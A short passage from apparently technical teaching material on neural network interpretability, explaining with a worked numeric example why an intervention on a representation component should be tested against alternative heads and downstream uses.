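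Mismatches can fail this check. At (2, 3, 3), setting $z_3$ to 0 moves the representation back into A's class region without changing either logit, so the mismatch has no effect on this head's output. Many other mismatches that leave the label unchanged will also fail this kind of check.

The intervention should therefore also be tested on other uses of the representation, such as a search for similar images or a new head. With the alternative head that uses $z_2 + z_3$ as the logit for B, the same change to $z_3$ lowers that logit from 6 to 3 and switches the prediction from B to A. If the change affects no use of the representation, the mismatch may reflect the chosen distance more than the network.
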